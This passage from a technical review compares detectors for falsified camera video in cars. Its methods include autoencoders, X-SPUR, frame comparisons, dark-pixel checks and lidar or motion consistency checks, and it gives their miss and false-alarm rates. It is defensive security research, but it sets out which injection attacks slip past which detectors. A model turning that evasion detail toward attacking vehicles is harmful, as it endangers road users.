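A detector trained on examples of one attack may miss a different one, and examples of attacks on real cars are scarce. Other teams have therefore trained their detectors on normal traffic alone, so that they raise an alarm at anything sufficiently unlike it.

In *Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection System for AVTP in Automotive Ethernet Networks* (2022), Alkhatib, Mushtaq and colleagues did this with the indoor recordings from the 2021 experiment. Their best detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. After training on normal traffic, it rebuilds normal packets fairly accurately and unfamiliar ones less accurately. The score is the average squared difference between the original bytes and the rebuilt ones.

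Alkhatib and colleagues scored windows of 8 to 40 successive packets. F1 rose with window length to about 0.98, partly because they counted a window as an attack if it contained even one replayed packet. Longer windows tended to contain more replayed packets, which made them easier to distinguish from normal traffic.

A threshold chosen for the best F1 can still produce many false alarms. Their best F1 came from a threshold only half a standard deviation above the average score of normal traffic. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 31 per cent of normal windows would exceed that threshold and be wrongly flagged. The scores are reconstruction errors, which need not follow a bell curve, so the true share could be much smaller.

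A later test suggests that the concern is justified. In *SeqWatch*, Leandro, de Araujo-Filho and colleagues ran the same kind of autoencoder on TOW-IDS, a set of recordings with several kinds of traffic and attack, but chose the threshold by another method. The autoencoder flagged 28 per cent of normal windows but still achieved an F1 of 0.983. The F1 was this high only because attack windows far outnumbered normal ones in the calculation. The reported precision and recall imply a ratio of about eight to one.

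Leandro and colleagues' own detector, SeqWatch, rebuilds a window of 128 packets one at a time, using each rebuilt packet to help produce the next. This should make it more sensitive to packet order. They explain that a false frame in injected video disturbs the sequence numbers, but a detector has to examine several packets to detect this. SeqWatch missed 2.1 per cent of the windows with injected video and flagged 5.5 per cent of normal windows.

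### Adding arrival times and the mix of protocols

*AERO* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also trained a detector on normal traffic and tested it on TOW-IDS, but gave it more kinds of information. The network recorded in TOW-IDS carries video, clock-synchronisation messages and CAN messages repackaged for Ethernet. An attack on one of these can change the mix of traffic as well as the contents of individual packets.

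*AERO*, a public code repository by the programmer sallysooo that reproduces the system, lists the system's three inputs. The first is a three-by-three table of how often a packet of one protocol follows a packet of the same or another protocol. If an attacker adds a burst of video packets, the entry for video followed by video goes up. The second input is a set of nine bytes from a fixed position in each packet. The third is the average, spread and skew of the gaps between arrivals for each protocol.

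A neural network condenses all of this into 16 numbers, the coordinates of a point. Training moves the points for normal traffic towards one centre, and the score for new traffic is the squared distance of its point from that centre. The reproduction by sallysooo does this for 2,048 packets at a time, roughly one second of traffic on this network.

AERO had an AUC of 0.9969 across the five attacks in TOW-IDS. An ordinary autoencoder that used only statistics about the gaps between packets reached 0.965, so arrival times account for much of what such a detector can find. This makes sense for attacks that flood the network or add packets to it.

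Timing is less reliable for compressed video because the normal rate varies. In the 2021 recordings, the average gap between video packets was 3.2 milliseconds indoors and 1.7 milliseconds in the moving car. Jeong and colleagues think this is probably because a changing scene produces more data. A simple limit on the packet rate could therefore cause false alarms on a busy street. The fixed rules for the Kia avoid this problem because they check the timing of whole frames, which should arrive at regular intervals whatever the camera is pointing at.

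### Scoring packets by surprise

AERO still relied on bytes and statistics chosen by hand. Kim and Jeong (2026) tried to avoid this in *X-SPUR* by treating packet headers as text and training a language model on them. (Seonghoon Jeong was also the lead author of the 2021 and 2024 papers.) A language model predicts each piece of a text from the pieces before it. Packet headers are very repetitive, so after training on enough normal traffic, the model can easily predict most of each packet.

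The software first separates the traffic into flows, each containing the packets that travel between a particular pair of programs on two devices. A standard network-analysis tool then writes out each packet's fields as text, including its addresses, length, counters and timestamps. Another program cuts this text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary of 16,000. The model processes ten successive packets from a flow at a time, along with the gaps between their arrivals. Kim and Jeong trained it on about 7 million of these ten-packet windows from normal traffic, then fine-tuned it on a smaller set.

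When the model runs on new traffic, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. X-SPUR then calculates the surprisal of the token that actually arrives:

surprisal = −log(probability of that token)

With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of 0.01, and a token with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. In one attack on CAN messages, the packets used a port number that never appeared in normal traffic. The port number had a surprisal close to 12, or a probability of about 1 in 160,000.

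A window can contain about 255 scored tokens, and an attack may affect only a few of them. Suppose that 12 tokens have a surprisal of 8 and the other 243 have a surprisal of 0.1. The window's average is 0.47, which might not look unusual. X-SPUR instead averages the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest surprisal, which here are those 12, and gets 8. It also calculates a second score from the top 3 per cent. Kim and Jeong kept both because the 3 per cent score was slightly better for attacks that disturb only one or two fields but almost entirely missed false clock-synchronisation messages.

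Smoothing then replaces each window's score with the average score of 63 successive windows in the same flow, centred on that window. This suppresses brief random peaks but preserves lasting rises.

The last step is to calibrate the scores, because some protocols are naturally harder to predict than others and no single threshold on the raw scores would suit them all. In a made-up example, normal CAN messages have an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and normal video has an average of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A score of 3 would be very unusual for CAN messages, at five standard deviations above their average, while a score of 6.5 for video would be only one standard deviation above average.

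X-SPUR therefore subtracts the protocol's average from each score and divides the result by the protocol's standard deviation. It ignores the sign, so traffic that is too predictable can also raise an alarm. It flags the window if the larger of the two calibrated scores is at least 3.91.

This approach lets an analyst trace an alarm back to particular fields. Each token belongs to a known field, so X-SPUR can rank the fields by surprisal without a separate program to explain the result. A high surprisal means only that the field is unusual, and Kim and Jeong found that the same fields caused both detections and many false alarms.

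### Strong overall, weak on injected video

X-SPUR had an AUC of 0.9987 on TOW-IDS, slightly above AERO's 0.9969. Kim and Jeong themselves say that this doesn't establish an advantage. When they trained the model five more times from different random starting points, its AUC averaged 0.9939 and never reached 0.9987. It is also unclear how much arrival times contribute, because removing them lowered the AUC by 0.0025, less than the standard deviation of 0.0041 between the repeated runs.

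The overall score hides large differences between attacks. Kim and Jeong give these miss rates for the two detectors:

| Attack | X-SPUR | AERO |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of CAN messages | 0.00% | 0.86% |
| Replayed CAN messages | 0.14% | 4.25% |
| Injected video | 15.77% | 2.43% |
| Flood of packets with random device addresses | 0.00% | 3.30% |
| False clock-synchronisation messages | 0.13% | 0.04% |

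X-SPUR detects floods and replayed CAN messages very well, but it is much worse at detecting injected video, the only attack in the table that involves a camera picture. Injected video makes up less than a fifth of the attack windows, so it has a limited effect on the AUC of 0.9987. The 15.77 per cent figure for injected video is therefore more relevant than the AUC to someone who wants to protect a camera link.

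The comparison with AERO needs some care, however, because the AERO reproduction bases each decision on far more evidence. It evaluates 2,048 packets from all the flows together, whereas X-SPUR evaluates ten packets at a time and, even after smoothing, bases each score on only 72 packets of one flow. Small changes in the software also affect the results. A modified version by sallysooo missed 4.0 per cent of injected video instead of 2.4 per cent.

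SeqWatch had a miss rate of 2.1 per cent, but it falsely flagged 5.5 per cent of all normal windows, compared with 0.81 per cent for X-SPUR, or 1.72 per cent if only video is counted. X-SPUR's published threshold makes its results look somewhat better, however, because Kim and Jeong chose the setting that gave the best F1 on the labelled test data, which would not be possible in a car.

### Why valid video is hard to see in the headers

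The injected packets in TOW-IDS are well formed and contain valid compressed video, and every field has a value that could occur in normal traffic. The injection resets two counters and a media timestamp, so a detector has to identify these values as wrong for that point in the stream.

The timestamp does little to help X-SPUR detect forged video, because the model can't predict even genuine timestamps. If a byte takes each of its 256 possible values equally often, the best any model can do is give each value a probability of 1 in 256. Every value, genuine or forged, then has a surprisal of 5.5. The real timestamp isn't quite this random, and Kim and Jeong found that the injection raised its surprisal a little. But X-SPUR averages the most surprising tokens, so the timestamp probably makes up much of the score for both genuine and false video.

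Compressed video data is no more helpful, because compression removes predictable patterns and leaves a header-based detector almost nothing to compare, whether the video is live or an old recording. With X-SPUR, the surprisal of the video data stayed low during the attack.

The counters are more useful, mainly where genuine and false packets meet. In the 2021 experiment, the two streams constantly interrupted each other, producing many jumps in the counters. During an unbroken run of false packets, the counters rise normally and jump only at the beginning and end. Across all five attacks, X-SPUR detected 99.6 per cent of the first and last attack windows in each flow, but 97.7 per cent of those in between. The difference is small and not specific to video, but it fits this explanation.

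X-SPUR's design may add to the difficulty. The model processes at most 256 tokens per window, or about 25 for each of the ten packets. Video packets with many fields could easily use more than that, and the model would then not process the last packets in the window.

X-SPUR relies heavily on smoothing because each window contains so little evidence. Without smoothing, it missed 97 per cent of the windows with injected video. If normal scores varied between 8 and 12 and injected video raised them by 1 on average, a single score of 11 would mean little, but an average that stayed near 11 for dozens of windows would be suspicious.

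Averaging adds a delay because it includes 31 later windows. On this network the median delay was 466 milliseconds, and in 5 per cent of cases it was more than 959 milliseconds. At 20 frames a second, these delays are about 9 and 19 frames, well below the 52 that Peri and Wool's thief needs.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the remaining 15.77 per cent, but each additional detection would bring roughly two false alarms. The windows that X-SPUR missed had a median score of 3.4, close to the threshold of 3.91, and about twice as many genuine video windows scored in the same range.

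### A replaced rear-view camera

X-SPUR did far better against false camera video in another car. In *CarDS*, Hellemans, Hamborg and colleagues (2025) recorded normal traffic and attacks in a commercial electric vehicle from 2020. In one attack, a different stream replaced the rear-view camera's video. The car sends this video over RTP, a protocol also common in internet calls.

Kim and Jeong trained a new copy of X-SPUR, with the same design, on normal traffic from this car. It missed only 0.03 per cent of the windows with replaced video. They also rebuilt AERO and trained it on the same traffic. Their version detected the replacement only part of the time, and its AUC for all the attacks on this car was 0.62.

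Packet length revealed the replacement, as it did for Park and Kim in the Genesis. The false stream evidently split its video into packets of different sizes from the real camera's, which X-SPUR could detect without any information about the picture. In TOW-IDS, by contrast, Leandro and colleagues give a single size of 434 bytes for the video packets, so length does not help in the same way.

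## What do the images themselves reveal?

Stripe and patch injection pass the header rules, and packet lengths reveal little when the video is uncompressed, as it is in the Kia, so detection has to rely on the images themselves. The simplest image checks compare each frame with the one before it, without recognising cars, signs or anything else. Peri and Wool base theirs on the assumption that successive frames of genuine video always differ, because the scene keeps changing, but never by much, because little can change in the 50 milliseconds between them. A frame identical to the previous one may be a repeat of an old picture, and one that differs too much may come from somewhere else.

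### Three ways to compare two frames

To find repeated pictures, Peri and Wool use the mean squared difference. The detector subtracts each pixel's old value from its new one, squares the result, and averages the squares over all N pixels:

mean squared difference = (1/N) × Σ (new pixel − old pixel)²

In an invented example, a frame has four pixels with the values 100, 102, 98 and 50, and the next genuine frame has the values 101, 100, 98 and 53. The differences are 1, −2, 0 and 3, their squares are 1, 4, 0 and 9, and the average of the squares is 3.5. If an attacker resends the first frame, the average is 0. The detector raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold, which could be 1 in this example. A frame showing a different place, with the values 20, 200, 180 and 90, would give an average of 6,082 and raise no alarm, because this check only detects frames that are too similar.

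While a car waits at a red light, its camera records nearly identical frames. Random sensor noise should still keep the difference between them above zero, though compression can remove some of that noise and shrink the difference.

Peri and Wool have two checks for frames that are too different. One uses a colour histogram, which counts how many of a frame's pixels fall into each of a set of colour ranges, or bins. They sort the pixels into 50 ranges of hue and 60 ranges of saturation (how strong the colour is), which makes 3,000 bins. They leave out brightness so that changes in the light matter less. If p is a bin's share of the pixels in the old frame and q is its share in the new one, the distance between the two histograms is

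distance = √(1 − Σ √(p × q))

with the sum taken over all the bins. The distance is 0 if the shares are all the same and 1 if the two frames have no colours in common.

Suppose there were only three colour bins, and a frame was 60 per cent grey road, 30 per cent blue sky and 10 per cent green leaves. If the shares in the next frame are 58, 31 and 11 per cent, its distance from the first is 0.016. If the next frame is instead a photograph of a leafy lane, with shares of 10, 10 and 80 per cent, its distance from the first is 0.55.

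The other check follows distinctive points, such as the corners of windows, from one frame to the next, using a standard technique for estimating movement in video (optical flow). For each point, the software searches the new frame for the place that best matches the point's old surroundings. The error is how badly that best match fits. The software library that Peri and Wool used calculates it, by default, as the average difference over the n pixels around the point:

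error = (1/n) × Σ |new pixel − old pixel|

In genuine video, most points reappear close by with a small error. If the points have no match, or the errors are large, the detector raises an alarm.

All three checks ran during the stop-sign replay on the test car. The mean squared difference raised an alarm throughout the attack because every false frame was the same photograph. The histogram and the tracked points did so only at the start and the end, when the video jumped from the real street to the photograph and back.

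### What the frame comparisons caught

Peri and Wool then measured error rates for the histogram and the tracked points, but not for the mean squared difference. They used 10,000 pairs of successive frames from their own car, recorded in spring daylight around their university. They took another 100,000 pairs, 100 from each of 1,000 videos, from BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos recorded by day and night in different kinds of weather. They scored each pair twice, once as recorded and once with the second frame falsified.

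Both checks worked well on full-frame injection. With the stop-sign photograph and the team's own recordings, the histogram check made no errors at any threshold between 0.35 and 0.45, so all genuine pairs scored below that range and all falsified ones above it. A full-frame red light was harder to detect. To miss fewer than 1 per cent of those frames, the detector had to flag more than 5 per cent of genuine pairs, which at 20 frames a second is more than one false alarm a second.

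When a false stripe covered roughly the top tenth of the picture, the histogram still had what Peri and Wool call an acceptable operating point, but point tracking did very poorly on both sets of recordings. The software had found few points to track in that part of the picture.

On BDD100K, neither check detected patches better than random guessing. On the team's own recordings, the histogram could still distinguish frames with a pasted stop sign from genuine ones, but less accurately than it could detect stripes. The BDD100K results are probably the better guide to ordinary driving, because the team's recordings came from one neighbourhood in spring daylight, which is about as easy a test as a colour check could have.

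Even these results may overstate how well the two checks work. In every falsified pair, the first frame was genuine and the second was false, which happens only when an attack begins. After that, the detector compares one false frame with the next. If both contain the same pasted sign in the same place, the sign adds nothing to the difference. Although the thief needs at least 52 false frames, a detector that looks for sudden changes gets only two good opportunities to notice them, one at the start and one at the end, after the car has stopped.

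### Why a small sign hardly changes the score

Each of these checks reduces more than two million pixels to a single number, and a small region has little influence on it. If an attacker replaces a share f of the pixels and everything else stays the same, the histogram distance can't be greater than √f.

The stop-sign stripe covers 11 per cent of the frame, so on its own it can produce a distance of at most 0.33, which is below the thresholds that worked perfectly for full frames. A detector that has to catch stripes therefore needs a lower threshold, and more genuine frames will exceed it.

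A square sign as tall as the stripe covers less than 1 per cent of the frame and can score at most 0.09. In practice it will score lower, because it reaches that maximum only if it completely removes some of the old frame's colours and adds only colours that frame lacked. Passing cars and trees also change the image during genuine driving, and on BDD100K these changes were evidently large enough to hide the sign.

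The same thing happens with tracked points. If the software follows 200 points and the pasted sign disturbs three of them, the other 197 still match as they would in genuine video. This is a weakness because the importance of a change has very little to do with its size, and a traffic light, for example, may take up only a few hundred pixels.

In *Real-time attack detection on robot cameras*, Lagraa, Cailac and colleagues (2019) studied robots that use ROS, a popular software framework in which programs exchange camera images without any protection. They compared successive frames in six ways, including a mean squared difference, a colour histogram and SSIM, a score for how closely two pictures match in brightness, contrast and structure.

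The software set its thresholds automatically, using scores from the first few thousand frames. It estimated how often extreme values should occur in normal video and chose thresholds that normal scores should very rarely reach. The test video showed a drive of about ten minutes and had more than 15,000 frames. In one set of tests, the software used 5,000 of them for calibration, so the detector was not ready until more than three minutes into the drive.

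Lagraa and colleagues tested the six measures on ten kinds of manipulation. Nearly all the measures detected six of these: a black frame, a white frame, a heavily blurred frame, a frame from the past, a run of identical frames and a run of black ones. They failed to detect the other four, which were a slight blur, a black rectangle over a car, a black rectangle over a traffic light, and a red light recoloured green. The team considered the histogram the best measure overall, but it would miss the recoloured light, which is one of the most dangerous small changes.

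### Learning what the next frame should look like

Comparing a frame with the previous one is a crude way to predict what should come next. Researchers then tried neural networks, which can learn from hours of driving how scenes usually develop. In *Intrusion detection on robot cameras using spatio-temporal autoencoders*, Amrouche, Lagraa and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder to reconstruct frames from a car's cameras and flagged those it reconstructed badly. They report better results than earlier methods in several scenarios. Alkhatib and colleagues later applied the same kind of network to packets.

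*EVENT*, by Aivatoglou, Oikonomou and colleagues, uses a neural network to predict the next frame from the last five, each reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The detector compares the prediction with the frame the camera delivers, using the mean squared difference and SSIM. The whole process takes about 43 milliseconds, which just fits between two frames at 20 frames a second.

The team trained the network on footage from a rear-facing car camera in ONCE, a public set of recordings from China. They tested it on other ONCE recordings, on footage from the front camera of a car in Greece, and on footage from a tram camera in Geneva that pointed down at the track. They inserted black frames, white frames, frames of random colours and frames from 150 places earlier in the same recording into each test set.

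| Recording | Inserted frames detected | Genuine frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ONCE, rear camera | 72 of 75 | 71 of 1,350 (5%) |
| Greek car, front camera | 61 of 61 | 221 of 1,800 (12%) |
| Geneva tram | 72 of 72 | 124 of 265 (47%) |

The network detected almost all the manipulation, but it also flagged many genuine frames. The Greek recording has about six frames a second, so a false-alarm rate of 12 per cent means a false alarm roughly every 1.4 seconds. On the tram, the network flagged nearly half of the genuine frames.

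The published F1 scores of 85, 81 and 77 per cent are averages over five classes of frame, and perfect scores on the black, white and random frames raise them. Aivatoglou and colleagues count every false alarm against the remaining class of manipulated frames, those from the past. For that class alone, their figures imply F1 scores of 30 per cent on ONCE, 13 per cent on the Greek car and 17 per cent on the tram.

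Frames from the past are the only realistic forgery in this test, since a white rectangle would be of little use to an attacker who wants a car to stop. The detector missed three forgeries, all of them past frames. The ONCE recordings have two frames a second, so 150 frames cover 75 seconds, long enough for a moving car to reach a different street. Detection got worse when the team used more recent frames. Aivatoglou and colleagues point out that old and new frames are especially hard to tell apart when the vehicle has stopped.

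They didn't test stripes or patches. In an image 64 pixels across, the Kia's stop sign would shrink to about five pixels, so it's hard to see how the prediction error could reveal it.

### A detector trained on three attacks

The most impressive recent figures come from a detector trained on examples of manipulated images. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) first measured how much damage false images would do to the driving of two existing self-driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning that each steering or braking decision changed what the cameras filmed next, so one mistake could lead to others.

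Three attacks were applied to the camera images. The first imitates the blur that results when sound waves disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The second adds the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference produces. The third makes faint changes to many pixels so that recognition software detects objects that aren't there. Only the third is a digital attack, and none of the three replaces part of the picture with a convincing road sign.

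The simulator's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack, 0.13 when every frame was blurred, and 36 when only one frame in eleven was blurred, or about two a second. The number of altered frames a detector can safely miss therefore depends on the attack. Peri and Wool's thief fails if the false sign disappears for a moment, but isolated bad frames were enough to make these programs drive dangerously.

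The other two attacks gave more erratic results. The strongest coloured strips stopped Transfuser almost immediately when they appeared in every frame, but did no harm when they appeared in every fourth frame. Yet milder strips in every fourth frame lowered the score to 13. All the runs used a single route of 1,130 metres, and a small difference in steering can change the rest of a run, so the individual scores are best read as rough indications.

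The AD² detector takes six images: the latest frame from the left, centre and right cameras, and the previous frame from each. It looks for two kinds of consistency. The three cameras have overlapping views, so they should agree about what they have in common, and the scene shouldn't change abruptly from one moment to the next. The processing goes as follows:

1. A small image-recognition network condenses each picture into 64 numbers.
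2. A transformer compares the results for the three cameras. (Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can relate every part of their input to every other part.)
3. A second transformer compares the latest moment with the previous one.
4. A final stage classifies the latest images as genuine, blurred, striped or containing ghost objects.

Sahu and colleagues trained their detector, AD², on 11,210 samples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It classified every test sample correctly. CyberDet, an earlier detector with about twenty times as many parameters, was right 98.1 per cent of the time. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics processor, compared with 0.26 for CyberDet, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle even on much slower hardware.

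A perfect score on a test of this size doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. The test included 1,780 genuine samples. Even with no mistakes among them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second. The samples also came from one simulated drive, so they resemble each other more than samples from different roads would.

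The larger reservation is that the detector was trained on all three attacks. Sahu and colleagues also tried a method that learns only from normal images and looks for outliers. It partly separated the blurred images from the genuine ones, but those with strips or ghost objects remained thoroughly mixed with the clean images. A simple measure of sharpness identified all the blurred samples, but only 12 per cent of those with strips and none of those with ghost objects. AD² evidently succeeded because it had learned what these particular manipulations look like.

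How it would handle a stripe, a patch or a replay is therefore unknown. A replay looks especially hard to detect because, if an attacker resent old frames from all three cameras together, the views would agree with each other and the scene would develop naturally, except when the false video began and ended.

Ready-made forgery detectors don't appear to solve this problem. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained detectors on edited video from a roadside camera. The detectors were about 50 to 55 per cent accurate, little better than chance.

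### Unusual is not the same as manipulated

A histogram distance or a prediction error measures how unusual an image is. The controller must detect manipulation, and these measures can flag a genuine image that is unusual or miss a manipulated one that looks ordinary.

Many genuine images are unusual. When a car leaves a tunnel, most of the frame can change within a fraction of a second. Low sun can wash out half the image, and fog can hide the corners that tracking software depends on. A lorry passing close to the camera blocks much of the scene with its blank side. Training a network doesn't solve this, because a sofa on a motorway will be as unfamiliar as any forgery if the training data contained nothing like it.

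Conversely, a manipulated image can look ordinary. Stop signs are common, so a frame with a well-made fake one may look more typical than a genuine frame taken in heavy rain. Changing the detection threshold can't fix this, because the genuine frame may have the higher anomaly score.

The published tests give only indirect evidence of how often unusual but genuine images cause false alarms. Peri and Wool dropped brightness from the histogram to make it less sensitive to lighting, but their BDD100K results don't separate fog or glare from clear weather. Aivatoglou and colleagues set their thresholds on the first 10 per cent of each recording, and they attribute the false alarms on ONCE to later roads, tunnels and landscapes that didn't resemble the beginning. AD² has one class for genuine images and one for blur caused by an attack. A dirty lens or a wet windscreen also blurs the picture,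 and it isn't clear how AD² would classify such an image.

An alarm about a genuine but unreadable picture can still be useful, because the controller shouldn't rely on a camera blinded by glare. But the right response may depend on the cause. In fog, a car can slow down and keep using what the camera still shows, whereas after an attack it shouldn't trust even a sharp, plausible picture.

One way around the problem is to measure something the scene can't affect. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with pixels that never receive light. Many sensors have a few columns of these at the edge, under an opaque cover, and use them as a reference for black. Fog, glare and passing lorries don't affect them, but electromagnetic interference does, because it disturbs the electronics that read out both covered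 and uncovered pixels.

In the laboratory, the values of the dark pixels in a frame had an average standard deviation of 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it. The detector raises an alarm when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold. Across four sensor models it had an AUC of 0.980 to 0.996, and at the threshold where the false alarm and miss rates were equal, both were between 0.9 and 4.2 per cent. Raising the sensor's temperature from 14 to 50 degrees barely changed the normal readings. The calculation takes 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

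Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in single frames don't matter much. They calculate that with a miss rate of 2.7 per cent, an attacker would have practically no chance of getting through 30 frames in a row. That calculation assumes that the chance of a miss in each frame is independent of the others. But interference weak enough to go undetected in one frame will probably go undetected in the next, so the attacker's real chance must be higher, though nobody has measured by how much.

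Most commercial sensors don't give users access to the covered pixels, so the team covered ordinary pixels with opaque material instead. A manufacturer would have to provide access to the sensor's own covered pixels or build the check into the camera. Even then, the check would detect only interference with the sensor or the cable that carries its raw signal. It would miss a stop sign that an attacker pastes into the video later, on the vehicle's network, because that doesn't change the covered pixels.

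## Can other sensors show that an image is false?

A stop sign pasted into the video may escape an image check, but it doesn't change the car's speed or the distances its lidar measures. A consistency check therefore uses one source of data to predict what another should show, measures the difference between prediction and observation (the residual), and raises an alarm if the residual stays large.

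### A worked example

Suppose that a car's wheel sensors give a speed of 10 metres a second and its camera takes 20 frames a second, so the car moves half a metre between frames. From earlier frames, the software has worked out that a lamp post is 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. If the lens has a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, the post appears 1,000 × 3/20 = 150 pixels right of centre. Half a metre further on, it should appear at 1,000 × 3/19.5 = 153.8 pixels. The detector therefore predicts a shift of 3.8 pixels and compares this with the next frame:

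| Video received | Shift of the post | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.6 pixels | 0.2 pixels |
| One still picture, sent repeatedly | 0 pixels | 3.8 pixels |
| Old video of a similar post, recorded at 9.5 metres a second | 3.6 pixels | 0.2 pixels |

A 2-pixel threshold would detect the still picture but not the old video. Real measurements are noisier than this because wheels slip, the car pitches over bumps, and the software sometimes mistakes one post for another. Averaging over many points and several frames reduces the noise.

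Averaging also hides small forgeries, as it does in image checks that track points from frame to frame. A large residual shows only that two sources don't match. A faulty wheel sensor could produce the same 3.8-pixel residual as a false image.

### Camera against motion sensors

Researchers compared video with motion sensor readings on phones before they did so in cars. *Video Liveness for Citizen Journalism* (2017) describes a program that estimates how far the picture shifts between consecutive frames and separately estimates the phone's movement from its accelerometer. The program then calculates how much it must stretch one record in time to match the other. A video that wasn't recorded with the accelerometer readings should match them poorly.

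*Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (Xu, Deng and Zhang) applies the lamp-post geometry to many points at once. The software finds corners and edges in the picture, calculates their three-dimensional positions from earlier frames, and uses the vehicle's estimate of its movement to predict where each should appear next. The residual is the average distance between the predicted and observed positions, after the software has adjusted the vehicle's estimated position to make the two fit as well as possible. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) developed the approach for self-driving cars in *PhyScout*, and this paper extends it to other robots.

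Xu, Deng and Zhang tested it on Apollo, an open-source self-driving program, in the CARLA simulator. When they falsified the car's estimated position, the residual rose to 132, against a threshold of 40. Across four kinds of attack, the detector succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time and took 64 to 82 milliseconds. It failed completely in fog, where the software could no longer find reliable points. It also raised false alarms on highways because fewer points stay stable at high speed, though the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

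In these simulations, the camera images were genuine, and the attacks changed the car's position or its list of detected objects. False video should produce the same kind of mismatch, as long as the movement estimate doesn't come from the video, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) also relies on the camera to detect other false data, in this case satellite positions. A model that processes both images and text infers the car's manoeuvre from the front camera's pictures and the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning, then checks whether it matches the satellite data. For instance, a satellite position that stays fixed while the car is moving doesn't match. The team validated the method on recordings from public roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama.

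A motion check seems best suited to detecting a still photograph injected while the car is moving, as in the Kia experiment. It is much less useful once the car has stopped, because a still picture then matches the wheel sensor readings.

### Does an object move as its class should?

Detecting a small forgery requires checking the individual object. In 2023, Man, Muller and colleagues introduced PercepGuard in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. It tests whether an object's movement fits its label. For example, a pedestrian on the pavement usually appears as a tall, narrow shape that drifts towards the edge of the picture as the car approaches, while a car in front is wider and tends to stay near the centre.

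The recognition software draws a box around each object, labels the object, and follows it from frame to frame. PercepGuard passes the position, height and width of the object's successive boxes to a recurrent neural network, which classifies the object from these alone. If the recognition software labels an object "person" and the network classifies it as a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

It wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine objects in BDD100K and 8 per cent in simulated video. Because these rates are per object, a street with 40 tracked objects would produce two false alarms on average at the lower rate. Man and colleagues found that five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, are enough for a decision. But their recordings had only five frames a second, so those five frames covered about a second of movement. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so that figure may be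 optimistic.

The team then simulated patches on cars that made the recognition software label them as people. PercepGuard detected almost all of these attacks, but only 86 per cent when the largest patches also distorted the boxes to deceive it. Adding two more inputs, the car's own speed and the object's relative velocity from lidar or radar, raised this to 99 per cent in a simulated dataset. Man and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker controls those sensors as well:

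| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.7% |

The car's own speed matters more than the lidar data because the network can already infer relative velocity from how quickly a box grows or shrinks, but it can't infer from the boxes alone whether the car is moving. A detected person who stays in the middle of the picture is plausible when the car is waiting at a crossing, but not when it is travelling at 40 miles an hour.

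Peri and Wool's attacker controls a computer on the Ethernet but can't reach the CAN bus. In the Kia, the attacker might also be able to reach the lidar and radar, which share an Ethernet switch with the camera. Speed readings that travel only over the CAN bus would stay genuine.

Man and colleagues also tested PercepGuard on the road. They projected images onto the back of a truck, or displayed them on a monitor mounted there, and filmed from a car behind. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed were pictures of people displayed while both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a normal walking pace. PercepGuard detected every stop sign that the recognition software accepted as real, because a stop sign shouldn't travel down the road. A sign pasted at a fixed place in the video would also appear to travel with the car, so PercepGuard might detect it. But Man and colleagues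 exclude attackers inside the vehicle's network, arguing that they might take over the whole system.

Later tests by other teams were less favourable. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), PercepGuard had an F1 of 0.781 on 147 sequences in which cars were mislabelled as pedestrians. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested it against an attack that shifts objects' boxes slightly without changing their labels, and it flagged 4 of 400 scenes. In *FlyTrap* (2025), its detection rate for an attack on cameras that follow a moving target averaged 2.8 per cent, less than its original false-alarm rate. PercepGuard was designed to find wrong labels, which the last two attacks do not produce.

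*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) represents the objects in a scene and their relationships as a network that extends over space and time, and assesses the scene as a whole. Yu and colleagues tested the system on recorded datasets and in real driving, and report that it also withstands attackers who know about it.

### Camera against lidar and radar

Lidar can test directly whether an object in the image is really there. If the video shows a car 30 metres ahead, but the lidar's light passes through that spot and reflects off a wall behind it, at least one of the sensors must be wrong.

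*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with vehicles that share lidar data. Each vehicle makes a map that marks the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown. The system raises an alarm when an object appears on ground that another vehicle has marked as free. It detected 91.5 per cent of fabrications, with a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. These figures may not carry over to cameras, because a camera and a lidar, unlike two lidars, measure different things.

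The difference matters most when only one sensor detects an object. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of how mirrors can deceive lidar, warns against simply discarding such objects. In poor light, a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects, and the car could hit it if the controller ignored it. The researchers added a thermal camera to their test vehicle as another source of evidence. Where the lidar reported a solid object that wasn't there, the thermal camera recorded only the background temperature.

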